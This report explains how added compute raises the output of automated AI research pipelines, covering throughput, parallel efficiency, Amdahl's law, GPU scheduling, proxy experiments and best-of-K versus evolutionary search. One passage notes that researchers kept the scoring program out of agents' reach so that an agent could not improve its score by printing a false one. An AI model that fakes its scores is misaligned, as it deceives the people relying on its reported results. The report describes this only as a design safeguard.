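# How extra compute raises the output of automated research

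## What an automated research pipeline is and what it uses compute for

An automated research pipeline is a computer system that carries out a cycle of research with little or no human help. Its AI agents are programs built around a language model that can edit files and run commands. They propose an idea, write code to test it, run the test and use the result to choose the next idea. *Autonomous scientific discovery*, a survey by Guo, Di and colleagues (2026), describes systems that connect reading the literature, forming hypotheses, running experiments and analysing data, and that use new evidence in later decisions. Many of the working examples are in machine learning, because experiments in that field are themselves computations. A pipeline uses compute, meaning processor time, to run both the agents and the tests.

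### One trial, step by step

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, published autoresearch, a small open-source project that reduces the loop to three files. A preparation file holds the data-loading and scoring code, which the agent cannot change. A training file holds a small language model and its training procedure, all of which the agent may rewrite. A plain-text file holds the agent's instructions. Every training run stops after five minutes. The score is validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of text it has not seen, so a lower score is better.

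Engineers at SkyPilot, which makes a tool for launching jobs on cloud processors, ran autoresearch themselves and published timings. One change their agent tried was to halve the batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update of its parameters. On a single graphics processor (GPU), a trial of that idea goes as follows:

1. **Read past results.** At the start, the log holds only the score of the unmodified training file, 1.003.
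2. **Propose.** The agent suggests halving the batch size, because more updates then fit into five minutes.
3. **Write code.** The agent edits the training file, which takes about 30 seconds.
4. **Run.** The GPU trains the model for five minutes while the agent waits.
5. **Score.** The locked scoring code computes the bits per byte.
6. **Record.** The agent keeps the edit if the score fell and restores the old file if it did not. It logs the outcome and plans the next trial, which takes about another 30 seconds.

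The whole pass takes about six minutes, so one GPU runs roughly ten trials an hour. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that improved training. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger but still small model and cut its training time by 11%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) credits the design's success to its single-number score, which either fell or did not, and its time limit, which stops a bad experiment from using up the budget.

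### Trials, evaluators and throughput

A *trial* is one complete pass through these steps. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar loop on three model-training tasks. They counted every submission as a trial, including crashes, because a crash report also informs the next proposal.

The *evaluator* is the program, instrument or person that scores a trial's result. In autoresearch it is the locked scoring code, and in a laboratory it may be a measuring instrument. Ning and colleagues kept the evaluator out of the agents' reach in every task. For example, when the goal was to shorten training time, a separate script measured the time, so an agent could not improve its score by printing a false one.

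Establishing a score may also take more than one run. Prime Intellect, a company that trains its own AI models, tested 18 models in *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*. Agents tried to bring a small language model to a target loss (a measure of prediction error) in as few training steps as possible. Because loss varies by chance from run to run, the evaluator accepted a record only if the average loss over eight runs of the same recipe was below the target by a margin. Not every research question has such a clear-cut evaluator, and Lotz and Wenzel (2026) conclude in *Research with AI Agents* that agents are most efficient where people can check the result against a predefined criterion.

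*Throughput* is the number of trials a pipeline completes per unit of time. Ning and colleagues write the time for one trial, τ, as the sum of running, evaluation, queueing and logging. With N agents submitting trials side by side, throughput is

T(N) = N × η / τ

where η is the *parallel efficiency*: the measured throughput with N workers divided by N times the throughput of one worker. If the workers never get in each other's way, η equals 1. On one of the three tasks, a single agent completed 2.26 trials per hour and ten specialised agents completed 18.15. Perfect scaling would have given 22.6, so η was about 0.80.

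### Two kinds of compute

*Agent compute* is the processor time used to run the AI models that propose, code and interpret experiments. *Experiment compute* is the processor time used to run the experiments, such as training runs and simulations. *R&D compute* is all the compute an organisation uses for research, including both of these.

In model training, running experiments usually costs more than running the agents. SkyPilot's agent had 16 GPUs and submitted about 910 trials in eight hours. The GPUs cost about $260 and the AI model about $9. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found a smaller gap on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. Experiments made up about 70–90% of the cost of most of its agents' runs. METR attributes this high share partly to its set-up, which gave each agent constant access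 to 32 GPUs and probably encouraged wasteful experiments.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports GPU time and token use for a different track of the same contest. Two agents made about 10,000 runs in two weeks. Each run used an average of about 1.4 hours on an H200 GPU and 2.4 million tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. The token count includes cached text, which takes much less compute to process than new text, so it overstates how much processing the agents required.

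The ratio between the two kinds of compute depends on what a test involves. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) ran one pipeline on five machine-learning tasks. Each search iteration could use eight CPU cores for 30 minutes on the least demanding task and four H100 GPUs for three hours on the most demanding. Experiments take an even larger share of compute at the scale of the largest models. METR notes that a developer may have to spend millions of dollars on training before learning whether a new pretraining method works at that scale.

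In mathematics, by contrast, agent compute should dominate, because checking a formal proof with a proof checker, or a proposed construction with a short program, takes little compute compared with the reasoning needed to find a candidate. In biology, testing a new protein takes laboratory staff, materials and days of waiting, none of which is compute. Experiment compute covers only the simulations and computer screening that come before the laboratory work, so it can be small even when the experiment is the most expensive part of the project. These expectations for mathematics and biology are inferred from how each field tests its results, whereas the cost figures from SkyPilot and METR are measurements from model training.

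An operator can also replace some experiment compute with compute for the agent's thinking. In *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of skill at choosing experiments, one setting made the agent keep thinking between experiments until it had generated 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. Across four settings, the model Opus 5.0 achieved more with the same experiment compute when it generated more tokens. Saponati argues more generally in *what if we make research compute-bound?* that two research systems can use equal compute and gain very different amounts of understanding, depending on which experiments they choose.

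### How the loop developed

The core loop of automated research came from automated tuning. In the early 2010s, researchers refined methods that chose a model's settings, such as its learning rate, trained the model, and used the score to choose new settings. Neural architecture search later applied the same cycle to the layout of the network. People still had to list in advance everything that could change. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind researchers published in *Nature*, loosened that restriction by having a language model write whole programs, which an evaluator then scored. The search led to new mathematical results. AlphaEvolve later extended the approach to a wider range of algorithms and to computing infrastructure. In 2024, Chris Lu and colleagues introduced The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI that added the work around the experiment, from forming a hypothesis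 to drafting the paper. It needed code templates from people and did not run experiments in parallel. A 2025 version dropped the templates, explored a branching tree of experiments in parallel, and produced a paper that a conference workshop accepted.

The systems of 2026 mostly changed how many agents work on a problem and what those agents share. Autoresearch went back to one agent editing one file and didn't write a paper, which made it practical to run hundreds of trials. Ning and colleagues gave up to ten agents separate specialities, such as architecture or data, and a shared record of every hypothesis, code change, score and crash. With that record, 200 trials yielded 16 improvements, compared with 3 in a control run without it. *AutoScientists* (2026) had agents agree on their research directions in shared forums, with no central controller. The Agentic Scientist, which Sakana AI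 released in October 2026, also drafts the research task automatically and checks whether the code tests the stated idea.

The Agentic Scientist starts from a task specification, which consists of a starting program, a scoring program and the rules. A person can write it, or an agent can draft it from a short brief. Several workers then run research cycles in parallel. In each cycle, an ideation agent, which can read files but not run experiments, writes a hypothesis, a plan and a checklist of criteria. A separate execution agent writes the code and tests it within a fixed budget. A worker replaces its best program only when a correct candidate scores strictly higher, and it shares its conclusions with the other workers at the end of the cycle. After the search, agents compare the winning program with baselines, remove its components one at a time to see which ones matter, and draft a paper.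 Researchers at Sakana AI used a development version to help produce a paper that the artificial-life conference ALIFE 2026 accepted. They chose the direction and checked the results themselves. They also had to tone down claims in the draft, including one of a significant advantage where two methods had performed about equally.

People disagree about whether agents improve on plain tuning. Some critics said autoresearch had rediscovered AutoML, the established practice of automating model design. Karpathy replied (quoted by Kahn) that older architecture search was far weaker than a language model that writes arbitrary code and learns from previous experiments. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) tested nine methods on the autoresearch task, each with 24 hours of GPU training and three repeats. A classical tuning method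 that adjusted only 14 settings lowered the score from about 0.991 bits per byte to 0.9768 on average. An agent free to rewrite the code reached 0.9770 with Claude Opus 4.6, then a frontier model, and 0.9814 with a smaller open model. The difference between the classical method and the Opus agent was much smaller than the spread between repeats, so the two roughly tied. The best result, 0.9739, came from a hybrid in which a classical optimiser handed about 30% of the trials to Opus 4.6. The task is small and depends heavily on good settings, and it leaves little room for new kinds of ideas that go beyond adjusting a fixed list of settings. Models have also improved since the test.

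### From compute to the pace of progress

Extra compute can speed up research only by way of several intermediate steps:

compute → trials → valid results → improvements → products → pace of progress

A valid result is a trial that followed the rules and returned a usable score. An improvement is a valid result that beats the best earlier one. A product is something people use, such as a training method, a program or a drug. The pace of progress is how fast a company or a whole field advances.

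Most trials drop out before producing an improvement. In the three main runs by Ning and colleagues, 1,197 trials gave 637 valid results and 45 improvements. If the drop-out rate stayed constant, twice the trials would still give twice the improvements. But the yield at any stage can fall as the volume grows, and improvements then increase less than in proportion to trials.

When compute was turned into trials, ten agents did about eight times the work of one. Not every trial gives a valid result. A crowded pipeline may leave jobs stuck in a queue or repeat the same crash, and about 700 of SkyPilot's 910 submissions returned a valid score. Returns decline most clearly in the search for improvements. In the longest run by Ning and colleagues, the first 200 trials produced 16 improvements and all 900 produced 36, so 4.5 times as many trials gave 2.25 times as many improvements. The total gain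 in score rose only from 0.73% to 0.81%.

METR's study provides evidence on the last two links. The maintainer of the NanoGPT speedrun judged that roughly 70% of the ideas from the two best agents were fit to merge into the shared code, but those ideas accounted for only 50–60% of the speed-up. The agents' gains of 1–1.5% equalled one or two typical human contributions, and METR concluded that agents working alone had so far barely affected progress in the contest.

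Small shortfalls compound over the five links. Suppose, for illustration, that doubling any quantity in the chain multiplies the next one by 1.74 (2 to the power 0.8). Doubling compute would then raise the pace of progress by only about 25%. Even a small rise is not guaranteed. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) does not assume that quality rises steadily with budget, because a larger budget can expose errors and allow replication but can also lead to more redundant searches and more overfitting to the test.

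## How extra processors become more experiments per day

The link from compute to trials is the easiest in the chain to measure, because a pipeline's log records when each trial ended. Extra processors increase the number of trials only if the pipeline supplies them with enough work, and pipelines vary widely in how well they do that.

### Two hundred trials in 11 hours instead of 88

Ning and colleagues calculate throughput as T(N) = N × η / τ, so it rises with the number of agents (N) and their parallel efficiency (η), and falls as the time per trial (τ) rises. Their measurements come from Parameter Golf, a contest to train the best language model that fits into 16 megabytes. The single agent ran 2.26 trials an hour, or one about every 26.5 minutes, and took about 88 hours to run 200. The ten specialists ran 18.15 trials an hour with an efficiency of 0.80, and finished 200 in about 11 hours.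 Without any interference, they would have needed just under nine hours.

The contest allows ten minutes for training and ten for evaluation, which leaves at least six minutes of the average trial for everything else, such as waiting for machines, writing the log, and the agent's reading and editing. With ten agents, each finished a trial about every 33 minutes, so sharing added roughly six and a half minutes to each trial. The agents shared one pool of GPUs and one cluster queue, and a file lock let only one of them write to their shared record at a time.

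The extra speed needed extra hardware, because each trial occupies eight H100 GPUs. Ten agents could use up to 80 at once, compared with eight for the lone agent. The count also includes trials that failed before they reached a GPU. At least 32 of the lone agent's 200 trials crashed this way, in a preliminary check. These quick failures raise the number of trials per hour, so it is only a rough guide to training runs per hour.

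Not every trial tests a new idea. Ning and colleagues grouped the proposals by wording and calculated an effective number of distinct ideas, which gives little weight to repeats. Ten agents with identical general instructions ran 16.79 trials an hour, nearly as many as the specialists, but their 200 trials contained only about 41 distinct ideas. The specialists' 200 trials contained about 135, and the lone agent's contained about 62. The specialists therefore produced roughly 12 distinct ideas an hour, the identical agents 3.5 and the lone agent 0.7. Similar wording is a crude test of similar ideas, but the gap between the two ten-agent teams is large.

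### How AIRA2 removed the waiting

An agent that waits for each result gains nothing from a second GPU unless the experiment itself can use both. MLE-bench is a set of past machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle in which training can take hours. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) reports that on the heavier tasks, an agent that waits in this way gets through only about 1 to 20 candidate solutions a day.

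A system that Meta released in March 2026 separates choosing experiments from running them. A central program, the orchestrator, keeps the candidate solutions and their scores in an in-memory database. Whenever a worker becomes free, the orchestrator gives it one or two earlier candidates to improve, usually high-ranking ones. Each worker is an agent with its own H200 GPU, 12 processor cores and 120 gigabytes of memory. It edits the code, runs it, reads the errors and submits a new candidate. A separate container with the same set-up scores the candidate, and the score goes into the database. Workers exchange ideas only through that database, and a crash in one container leaves the others running.

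AIRA2 starts a new candidate on each GPU as soon as the previous one finishes, so no GPU has to wait for the others. Many evolutionary searches instead work in generations, starting a new batch only when the whole previous batch has finished. If eight candidates, one per GPU, take one hour, two hours and so on up to eight, a search by generations starts its next batch after eight hours, having used 36 of the 64 available GPU-hours.

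Hambardzumyan and colleagues report that eight GPUs gave about eight times the throughput of one, an efficiency close to 1. The eighth GPU therefore added about as much throughput as the first, though scores rose by much less than eightfold. Each GPU belongs to a single worker, so it may still sit idle while that worker's agent reads logs or writes code. The designers accepted this idle time to avoid scheduling a shared pool.

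### Serial time and Amdahl's law

*AutoScientists* measured a less favourable case. It kept the agents, the model and the task (five-minute training runs from autoresearch) the same and changed only the number of GPUs. One experiment took 9.7 minutes on average with one GPU, 6.4 with two and 4.4 with four. Four GPUs gave only 2.2 times the throughput of one, because the agents' reasoning and file handling took as long as before.

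Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl set out in 1967, describes this situation. If a fraction s of a job is serial, meaning that extra processors cannot shorten it, then N processors speed up the whole job by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s) / N)

The speed-up never exceeds 1/s, however large N becomes. The three measurements fit a model in which each experiment takes a fixed 2.75 minutes plus 7.0 minutes divided by the number of GPUs. The serial fraction s is then about 28%, which limits the speed-up to about 3.5.

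| GPUs | Minutes per experiment, measured | Minutes per experiment, fitted | Experiments per day | Parallel efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.7 | 9.8 | 148 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 6.3 | 225 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 327 | 0.55 |
| 8 | – | 3.6 | 397 (fitted) | 0.34 (fitted) |
| No limit | – | 2.8 | 524 (fitted) | – |

The fit is rough because it rests on only three points, and the last two rows extend it beyond what the team measured. The fixed part is also specific to this version of the software. *AutoScientists* suggests that it would shrink if each GPU started the next queued experiment as soon as it was free, much as AIRA2's workers do. Applying the same law to Ning and colleagues' ten agents gives a serial fraction of under 3% and a maximum speedup of about 37 times, if serial work caused the whole loss. Those agents did their thinking in parallel, so little of it delayed the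 others.

*AutoScientists* divides its agents into experimenters, which run the tests, and analysts, which propose them, and gives a rule for how many of each to run. The operator provides just enough experimenters to run as many experiments at once as the hardware allows. The operator then uses a small pilot to find the smallest number of analysts beyond which adding more improves neither the results nor the variety of proposals. Duplicate proposals, rediscovered dead ends and empty queues are signs of too many agents. A queue full of near-identical ideas is a sign that more analysts are needed.

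In tests of groups of 2, 4, 9 and 14 agents on three tasks, the group of 14 was never the best. Extra agents are especially wasteful when they cannot see each other's results. In a run with six isolated agents, five separately found the same first improvement, halving the batch size, within their first two experiments. Duplicates like these made up roughly a third of the run's 50 experiments.

### Long runs and results that must come first

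Some experiments take hours no matter how many GPUs are available. *ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that measures how long agents take to answer a research question with a fixed set of GPUs. The GPUs are simulated by replaying recorded training runs and evaluations at their original speed, so the right answer is known and a test needs no real hardware. One task is to produce a table of 40 evaluations that take 36.1 GPU-hours in total, including one that takes 8.1. On four GPUs, the best schedule starts that evaluation first and finishes everything in 9.06 hours. Doubling to eight GPUs would save less than an hour, because the longest evaluation would still take 8.1 hours.

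Starting the long job late wastes more time than that. None of the files listed how long each evaluation would take, and across three tasks of this type, the agents started the longest one a median of 3.4 hours into the task. An 8.1-hour job started at that point ends at 11.5 hours. Agents had trouble predicting the length even when the researchers made them write a plan with time estimates. On the version with eight GPUs, every plan underestimated the longest evaluation relative to the others, by a factor of 1.4 to 12.

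Another limit is that some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four agents, each with eight GPUs, 104 hours to post-train a small language model, turning a raw text predictor into a model that follows instructions and solves problems. The winning recipe used fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, merging of several models and a final round of training on the merged model's own best answers, with each stage starting from the output of the previous one. A typical reinforcement-learning job took 1.6 hours and a full evaluation 26 minutes, so an agent that waited for both before every decision could make only about 50 decisions in 104 hours. More GPUs would let an agent run other experiments at the same time, but they would allow more of these sequential decisions only if they also made the jobs or evaluations faster.

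The four agents avoided part of the problem by running several experiments at once. Together they ran 500 jobs, about 115 a day. The software ran every job in the background and sent each result to the agent as soon as it arrived, so the agent could plan the next experiment while others were still running.

Some researchers deliberately run experiments one at a time. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) had one agent redesign an image-recognition network this way. Parallel trials would have been faster, but they thought running them would make it harder to attribute each result to a single change. In ten weeks, the agent completed about 130 runs of five minutes or more, fewer than two a day, and the longest lasted about six days.

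### Idle GPUs and unneeded work

Parallel hardware also needs an agent or program that can manage it. *ResearchGym* (February 2026), a test of agents on research tasks, added a tool for launching several training runs at once. The tool didn't help and sometimes made results worse. In one case, an agent started three jobs and got back only empty logs. Agents spent their time debugging such failures instead of testing more ideas.

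GPU use in Athanor had changed greatly by October, with a newer model (Claude Opus 5.5) and software that took over job handling. Jobs held the GPUs for 93% of the available hours, and GPUs sat idle waiting for their agents less than 1% of the time. The agents spent 87% of their time waiting for jobs. According to their own readings, the GPUs were computing for only about 75% of the available hours, because the jobs holding them took time to start up and each reinforcement learning step had to wait for the longest answer in its batch.

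A GPU can also be busy with unnecessary work. Pakhomov and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 which of nine optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training, met a stated standard for speed and loss. The agent ran all 50 training runs to the end. Its answer was correct and its GPUs were busy 93% of the time, but it took 19.0 hours. Eight of the nine optimisers could have been ruled out within their first half hour. A schedule that stopped them then and finished only the runs still needed took 4.0 hours on the same four GPUs. Completing all 50 runs in that time would need at least 18 GPUs.

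The comparison somewhat favours the short schedule because its designers knew which optimiser would pass. Even so, they calculate that a plan that gave every optimiser its full five runs, and stopped each run once the outcome was certain, would take 6.5 hours.

Across nine tasks and eight models, agents without help spent 52% of their GPU time on work needed for the answer and 22% on unneeded work, while the remaining 26% was idle. Pakhomov and colleagues kept only tasks on which agents wasted time, so these shares do not describe automated research in general. Simple remedies can fail to fix this waste. When the researchers told two of the models to keep every GPU busy, the share of time in which a GPU sat idle while a job was ready to run fell from 5.9% to 0.5%, but unneeded work rose from 21% to 26%.

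A better remedy was to have the agent write down each job's purpose before any job started. Small tests that could rule out an option ran first, and an ordinary program launched the jobs and cancelled any that early results had made pointless. Across five models, this removed more than 80% of the extra time, although the researchers had tuned the method on the same nine tasks they used to test it.

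### Smaller experiments and cheaper agents

A *proxy experiment* is a smaller or shorter test that stands in for the one a researcher cares about. It may use a smaller model, less data or only the first part of a training run, as when a schedule drops an optimiser after half an hour. The proxy has to rank the candidates roughly correctly, so that the best ones go on to a full test, but it doesn't have to predict their final scores.

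Proxies raise throughput on the hardware an operator already has, but serial time limits this gain too. If autoresearch cut its training runs from five minutes to one and the agent still needed a minute for its own work, each trial would shrink from six minutes to two, so throughput would triple rather than increase fivefold.

Cheaper AI models help where agents take up much of the budget, which they usually don't in model training. Zhou and colleagues put the cost of their campaign at about $11,800, of which agent inference was 9%, so free agents would have let them buy only about a tenth more GPU time. In the optimiser example, the agent's tokens cost about $2 and the GPU time about $520. Pakhomov and colleagues price four H100s at about $27.50 an hour. A typical run with their planning method cost less than $15 in tokens, even with Opus 5.5, the most expensive of the three Claude models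 they tried. A cheaper agent that wastes one extra hour on those GPUs therefore loses more money than it could save. In fields such as mathematics, where agent compute probably dominates the budget, halving the price of the agent could nearly double the number of attempts.

A smaller model may also be faster, and the model's speed matters more as GPUs are added. If a faster model halved the fixed 2.75 minutes in the *AutoScientists* fit, throughput would rise by about 16% with one GPU and 44% with four.

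Proxies fail when the ranking of candidates changes with scale. Safdar and Saadeldin found three such reversals when their agent moved from a 5.8-million-parameter network that sorted images into 10 classes to a 22-million-parameter network that sorted them into 100. Mixup, which blends pairs of training images, lowered accuracy by 0.68 percentage points in the small setting and raised it by 0.77 in the larger one. Label smoothing, which trains the network to be less certain of its answers, lowered accuracy by 0.13 points in the small setting and raised it by 0.30 in the larger one. Removing drop-path, which switches off random parts of the network during training, raised accuracy by 0.46 points in the small setting and lowered it by 0.60 in the larger one.

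All three techniques keep a network from fitting its training data too closely. A likely explanation is that the small network had too little capacity to need them. But the evidence is a single case study in which the number of classes and the size of the network changed together, so their effects can't be separated. Differences as small as 0.13 points may also be due to chance.

Short runs can mislead in the same way, so a pipeline that relies on them may discard good ideas. On a task of predicting magnetic interactions between atoms, one of AIRA2's workers gave its model a second quantity to learn, and the score fell. But the model had trained for only 15 minutes of a nine-hour allowance and was still improving. The next trial used the same idea with a larger model and much longer training, and it scored well enough for a bronze medal.

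Some research has no good proxy. Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun can compare all their runs by one measure of loss, but Zhou and colleagues point out that post-training has no equivalent. Its stages optimise losses on different scales, so the only way to judge a recipe is to train the model and test it. Where a proxy exists, its results need checking at the larger scale. Safdar and Saadeldin recommend recording the scale at which each finding held, and repeating the most important tests whenever the scale changes. Their agent carried its old settings over without comment and retuned them only after a person told it to.

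## How much more experiments improve the best result

How much extra trials improve the best result depends on how widely the results vary and on whether later attempts learn from earlier ones.

### Keeping the best of K attempts

The simplest way to use extra trials is *best-of-K*: run K attempts that share nothing and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ (a measure of how widely they spread around the mean). The expected best score is then

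μ + σ × a(K)

where a(K) is the expected maximum of K draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The chance that all K draws fall below a level z is Φ(z)^K, where Φ(z) is the chance that a single draw does, and numerical integration turns this into a(K).

| Attempts (K) | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
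| 1 | 0 | – |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.73 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.61 |

A common approximation for a(K), √(2 ln K), captures the slow growth but is too high for these values of K. For 100 attempts, it gives 3.03 instead of 2.51.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, compared the normal model's predictions with results from real agents on 12 tasks, ranging from GPU code to formal proofs. They collected about 100 independent 12-hour runs per task from a small open language model, Qwen3.8-27B. In one task, classifying the nodes of a network, a single agent averaged 52.1 points with a standard deviation of 11.8. The normal model predicts 70.3 for the best of ten agents, and the measured figure was 69.1. Across the 12 tasks, 20 agents achieved between 60% and 94% of the gain from about 100 agents. The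 normal model predicts 74%.

The formula fails when many attempts crash or when scores cluster near the maximum. On an advertising-placement task, a long tail of failed runs widened the spread to 17.9 points around a mean of 62.0. The formula then predicts that the best of 100 agents will score 107, though the maximum score is 100.

Because the gain is a multiple of σ, extra attempts add little when every attempt scores about the same. Wang and colleagues saw this with GPT-5.6-sol, a stronger model whose scores were high and varied little from run to run. *Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas and colleagues, 2026) measured how the spread depends on difficulty by giving three small models logic puzzles with between 10 and 100,000 variables. The scores varied most when a model achieved about half of what a strong conventional solver achieved, and hardly at all when every run succeeded or every run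 failed. Independent attempts therefore help most on problems at the edge of a model's ability.

### When attempts build on each other

In best-of-K, no attempt uses the results of earlier ones. An *evolutionary search* makes new attempts by altering or combining the best earlier ones, so the average attempt can improve as the search goes on.

In an idealised case, building on earlier results could improve the best result far more than independent attempts would. Suppose 100 attempts are run in ten rounds of ten. Each round starts from the best result of the previous round, and the new scores scatter around that result with the same standard deviation every time. Each round then adds 1.54 standard deviations on average, for a total of 15.4, whereas 100 independent attempts gain 2.5. Real searches fall far short of 15.4, because most changes to a good program make it worse and the remaining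 improvements get harder to find.

AIRA2, the Meta system whose workers share a database of candidates, searches in this way. Its orchestrator ranks the n candidates by score and picks the one at rank r with probability proportional to (n − r + 1)^5. With ten candidates, it picks the best about 45% of the time and one of the bottom five about 2% of the time. A worker usually modifies one candidate, but in 15% of cases it combines two.

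Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested the system on 30 Kaggle competitions, with three 72-hour runs on each. They scored the solutions on data that the agents could not see. They report percentile rank, the share of other leaderboard entries that the agent's solution would have beaten. The standard errors are between three and four points.

| Search | Model | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
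| Evolutionary, 1 GPU | Gemini 3.0 | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Evolutionary, 4 GPUs | Gemini 3.0 | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| Evolutionary, 8 GPUs | Gemini 3.0 | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Best-of-K, 8 GPUs | Gemini 3.0 | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| Evolutionary, 8 GPUs | Gemini 3.1 | 71.7 | 81.5 | 83.1 |

At 24 hours, going from one GPU to four raised the percentile rank by 14.4 points, and going from four to eight raised it by only 0.6. That difference is well within the margin of error, and at 72 hours the system with four GPUs was slightly ahead of the one with eight.

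In the best-of-K version, workers didn't share results, and each started over after every submission with no memory of earlier attempts. The score rose quickly at first but gained only 1.2 points between 24 and 72 hours. The eight GPUs ended at 65.2, close to the 63.5 that a single GPU reached with evolutionary search, though they got there sooner. When the eight GPUs shared results, they scored about 11 points higher than without sharing.

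Evolutionary search also made parallel work more efficient per GPU-hour. After 24 GPU-hours, eight GPUs running for three hours were 3.1 points ahead of one GPU running for a day, and by 144 GPU-hours the lead had grown to 7.5 points. Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute the advantage to a more varied set of candidates, which makes the search less likely to get stuck.

Switching to a better model helped more than adding the last four GPUs. With Gemini 3.1, the system took three hours to reach a result that had taken 24 hours with Gemini 3.0, so at that level the newer model had about the same effect as eight times the compute.

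The averages also hide large differences between competitions. With eight GPUs and Gemini 3.0, the system had reached the 100th percentile in a plant-disease competition after three hours. In a competition to detect toxic comments, it was at the 8th percentile after both three and 72 hours. In another, to predict the appeal of pet photos, it climbed from the 54th percentile to the 89th.

### A formula for workers and hours

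Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted a formula to the runs with Gemini 3.0. It gives the percentile rank P for N workers, each with its own GPU, after t hours:

P = 100g / (g + 1)

g = a × log(ct + 1) × log(bN + 1)

The fitted values are a = 0.973, c = 2.631 and b = 4.854. The two logarithms make the returns to extra workers and extra hours diminish, and the first line keeps P below 100. For eight workers and 24 hours:

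1. log(2.631 × 24 + 1) = log(64.1) = 1.807
2. log(4.854 × 8 + 1) = log(39.8) = 1.600
3. g = 0.973 × 1.807 × 1.600 = 2.81
4. P = 100 × 2.81 / 3.81 = 73.8

The measured value was 71.8. For one worker, the formula gives 57.4 and the measured value was 56.8. For four workers, the formula gives 69.7 and the measured value was 71.2. To give these values, the formula must use base-10 logarithms and time in hours. Natural logarithms would give 88 for one worker and 94 for eight, far above anything the system achieved with this model.

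The formula also suggests how to divide a fixed budget of C GPU-hours. The product of the two logarithms is largest when bN equals ct, which gives N = √(cC/b). For 24 GPU-hours, the best split is about four workers for six hours. For 192 GPU-hours, it is about ten workers for 19 hours. When the budget doubles, the best split has about 1.4 times as many workers running for 1.4 times as long. At the best split, increasing compute tenfold, from 192 to 1,920 GPU-hours, would raise the predicted percentile rank from 74 to 82.

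That last prediction goes well beyond the data, which stop at eight workers and 72 hours. The designers also chose a formula that approaches 100 as compute grows, so the fit could not have shown a lower ceiling. At 72 hours, the fitted formula predicts 74 for four workers and 78 for eight, although the measured values were nearly equal.

For Gemini 3.1, the researchers kept b the same, re-estimated a and c from runs with one and two workers, and predicted the results for eight workers. The typical error was 3.6 points, but the formula was much less accurate early on. It gives 62 at three hours, when the system had reached 71.7.

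### Nine hundred trials on one recipe

Ning and colleagues followed a single search on the Parameter Golf contest for much longer. The score is again validation bits per byte, where lower is better.

| Arrangement | Trials | Best score | Improvements found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe | – | 1.0810 | – |
| Ten specialists, shared record | 200 | 1.0731 | 16 |
| The same run, continued | 900 | 1.0722 | 36 |
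| Ten identical agents, shared record | 200 | 1.0745 | 10 |
| One agent, with its record | 200 | 1.0754 | 14 |
| Ten specialists, no shared record | 200 | 1.0774 | 3 |

Per trial, the last 700 lowered the score by only about one-thirtieth as much as the first 200.

Removing the shared record hurt more than any other change. The specialists without it reached 1.0774 at trial 75 and did not improve on that in the remaining 125 trials. About 62% of their trials exceeded the contest's limit on evaluation time, compared with 19% when they had the record. The best recipe was already close to that limit, and new sessions had no way to know this without the record. The ten identical agents had the record, but 59% of their trials still ran over. Each arrangement ran only once, so differences of about 0.001 between them could be due to chance.

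The record also let agents reuse good ideas from failed trials. Trial 587 added a term to the objective the model optimises while adapting to text it has already been scored on. The score improved, but the submission was 2,056 bytes over the contest's size limit. In trial 596, an agent kept the idea, freed enough space and achieved the run's best score so far. An independent attempt would have had to discover both the new term and the way to free space at once.

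How much a search gains also depends on its starting point. The Parameter Golf recipe had already set a public record, but the recipe for a second task, NanoChat, had an obvious weakness. One agent noticed that part of the model ran slowly on the available GPUs and replaced it with a faster version. Later agents used the time this saved to train on more text. The model's score on a set of language tests rose from 0.1618 to 0.2241 within 25 trials, and the other 175 trials added only 0.0003.

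*AutoScientists* compares easy and hard starting points on the autoresearch task. From the usual start, its team of agents needed 34 experiments to reach a score that took a single agent 65. When both started from a recipe that the team had already improved, the single agent found no further improvements in 100 experiments, while the team found seven.

### Why searches get stuck

Cai and colleagues found that runs of the same agent on the same task often level off at very different scores, so a search can level off while large improvements are still possible. On one programming problem, eight runs ended with scores between 68.3 and 100.0, and large amounts of extra compute did not close the gaps.

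To see where each run had searched, the researchers showed a language model three submissions at a time and asked which of two was more like the third. They used its answers to draw a map that places similar solutions close together. Submissions from one run tended to stay in a small region of the map, which the researchers call an *idea basin*. An agent that settled early on a mediocre approach spent most of its budget refining it.

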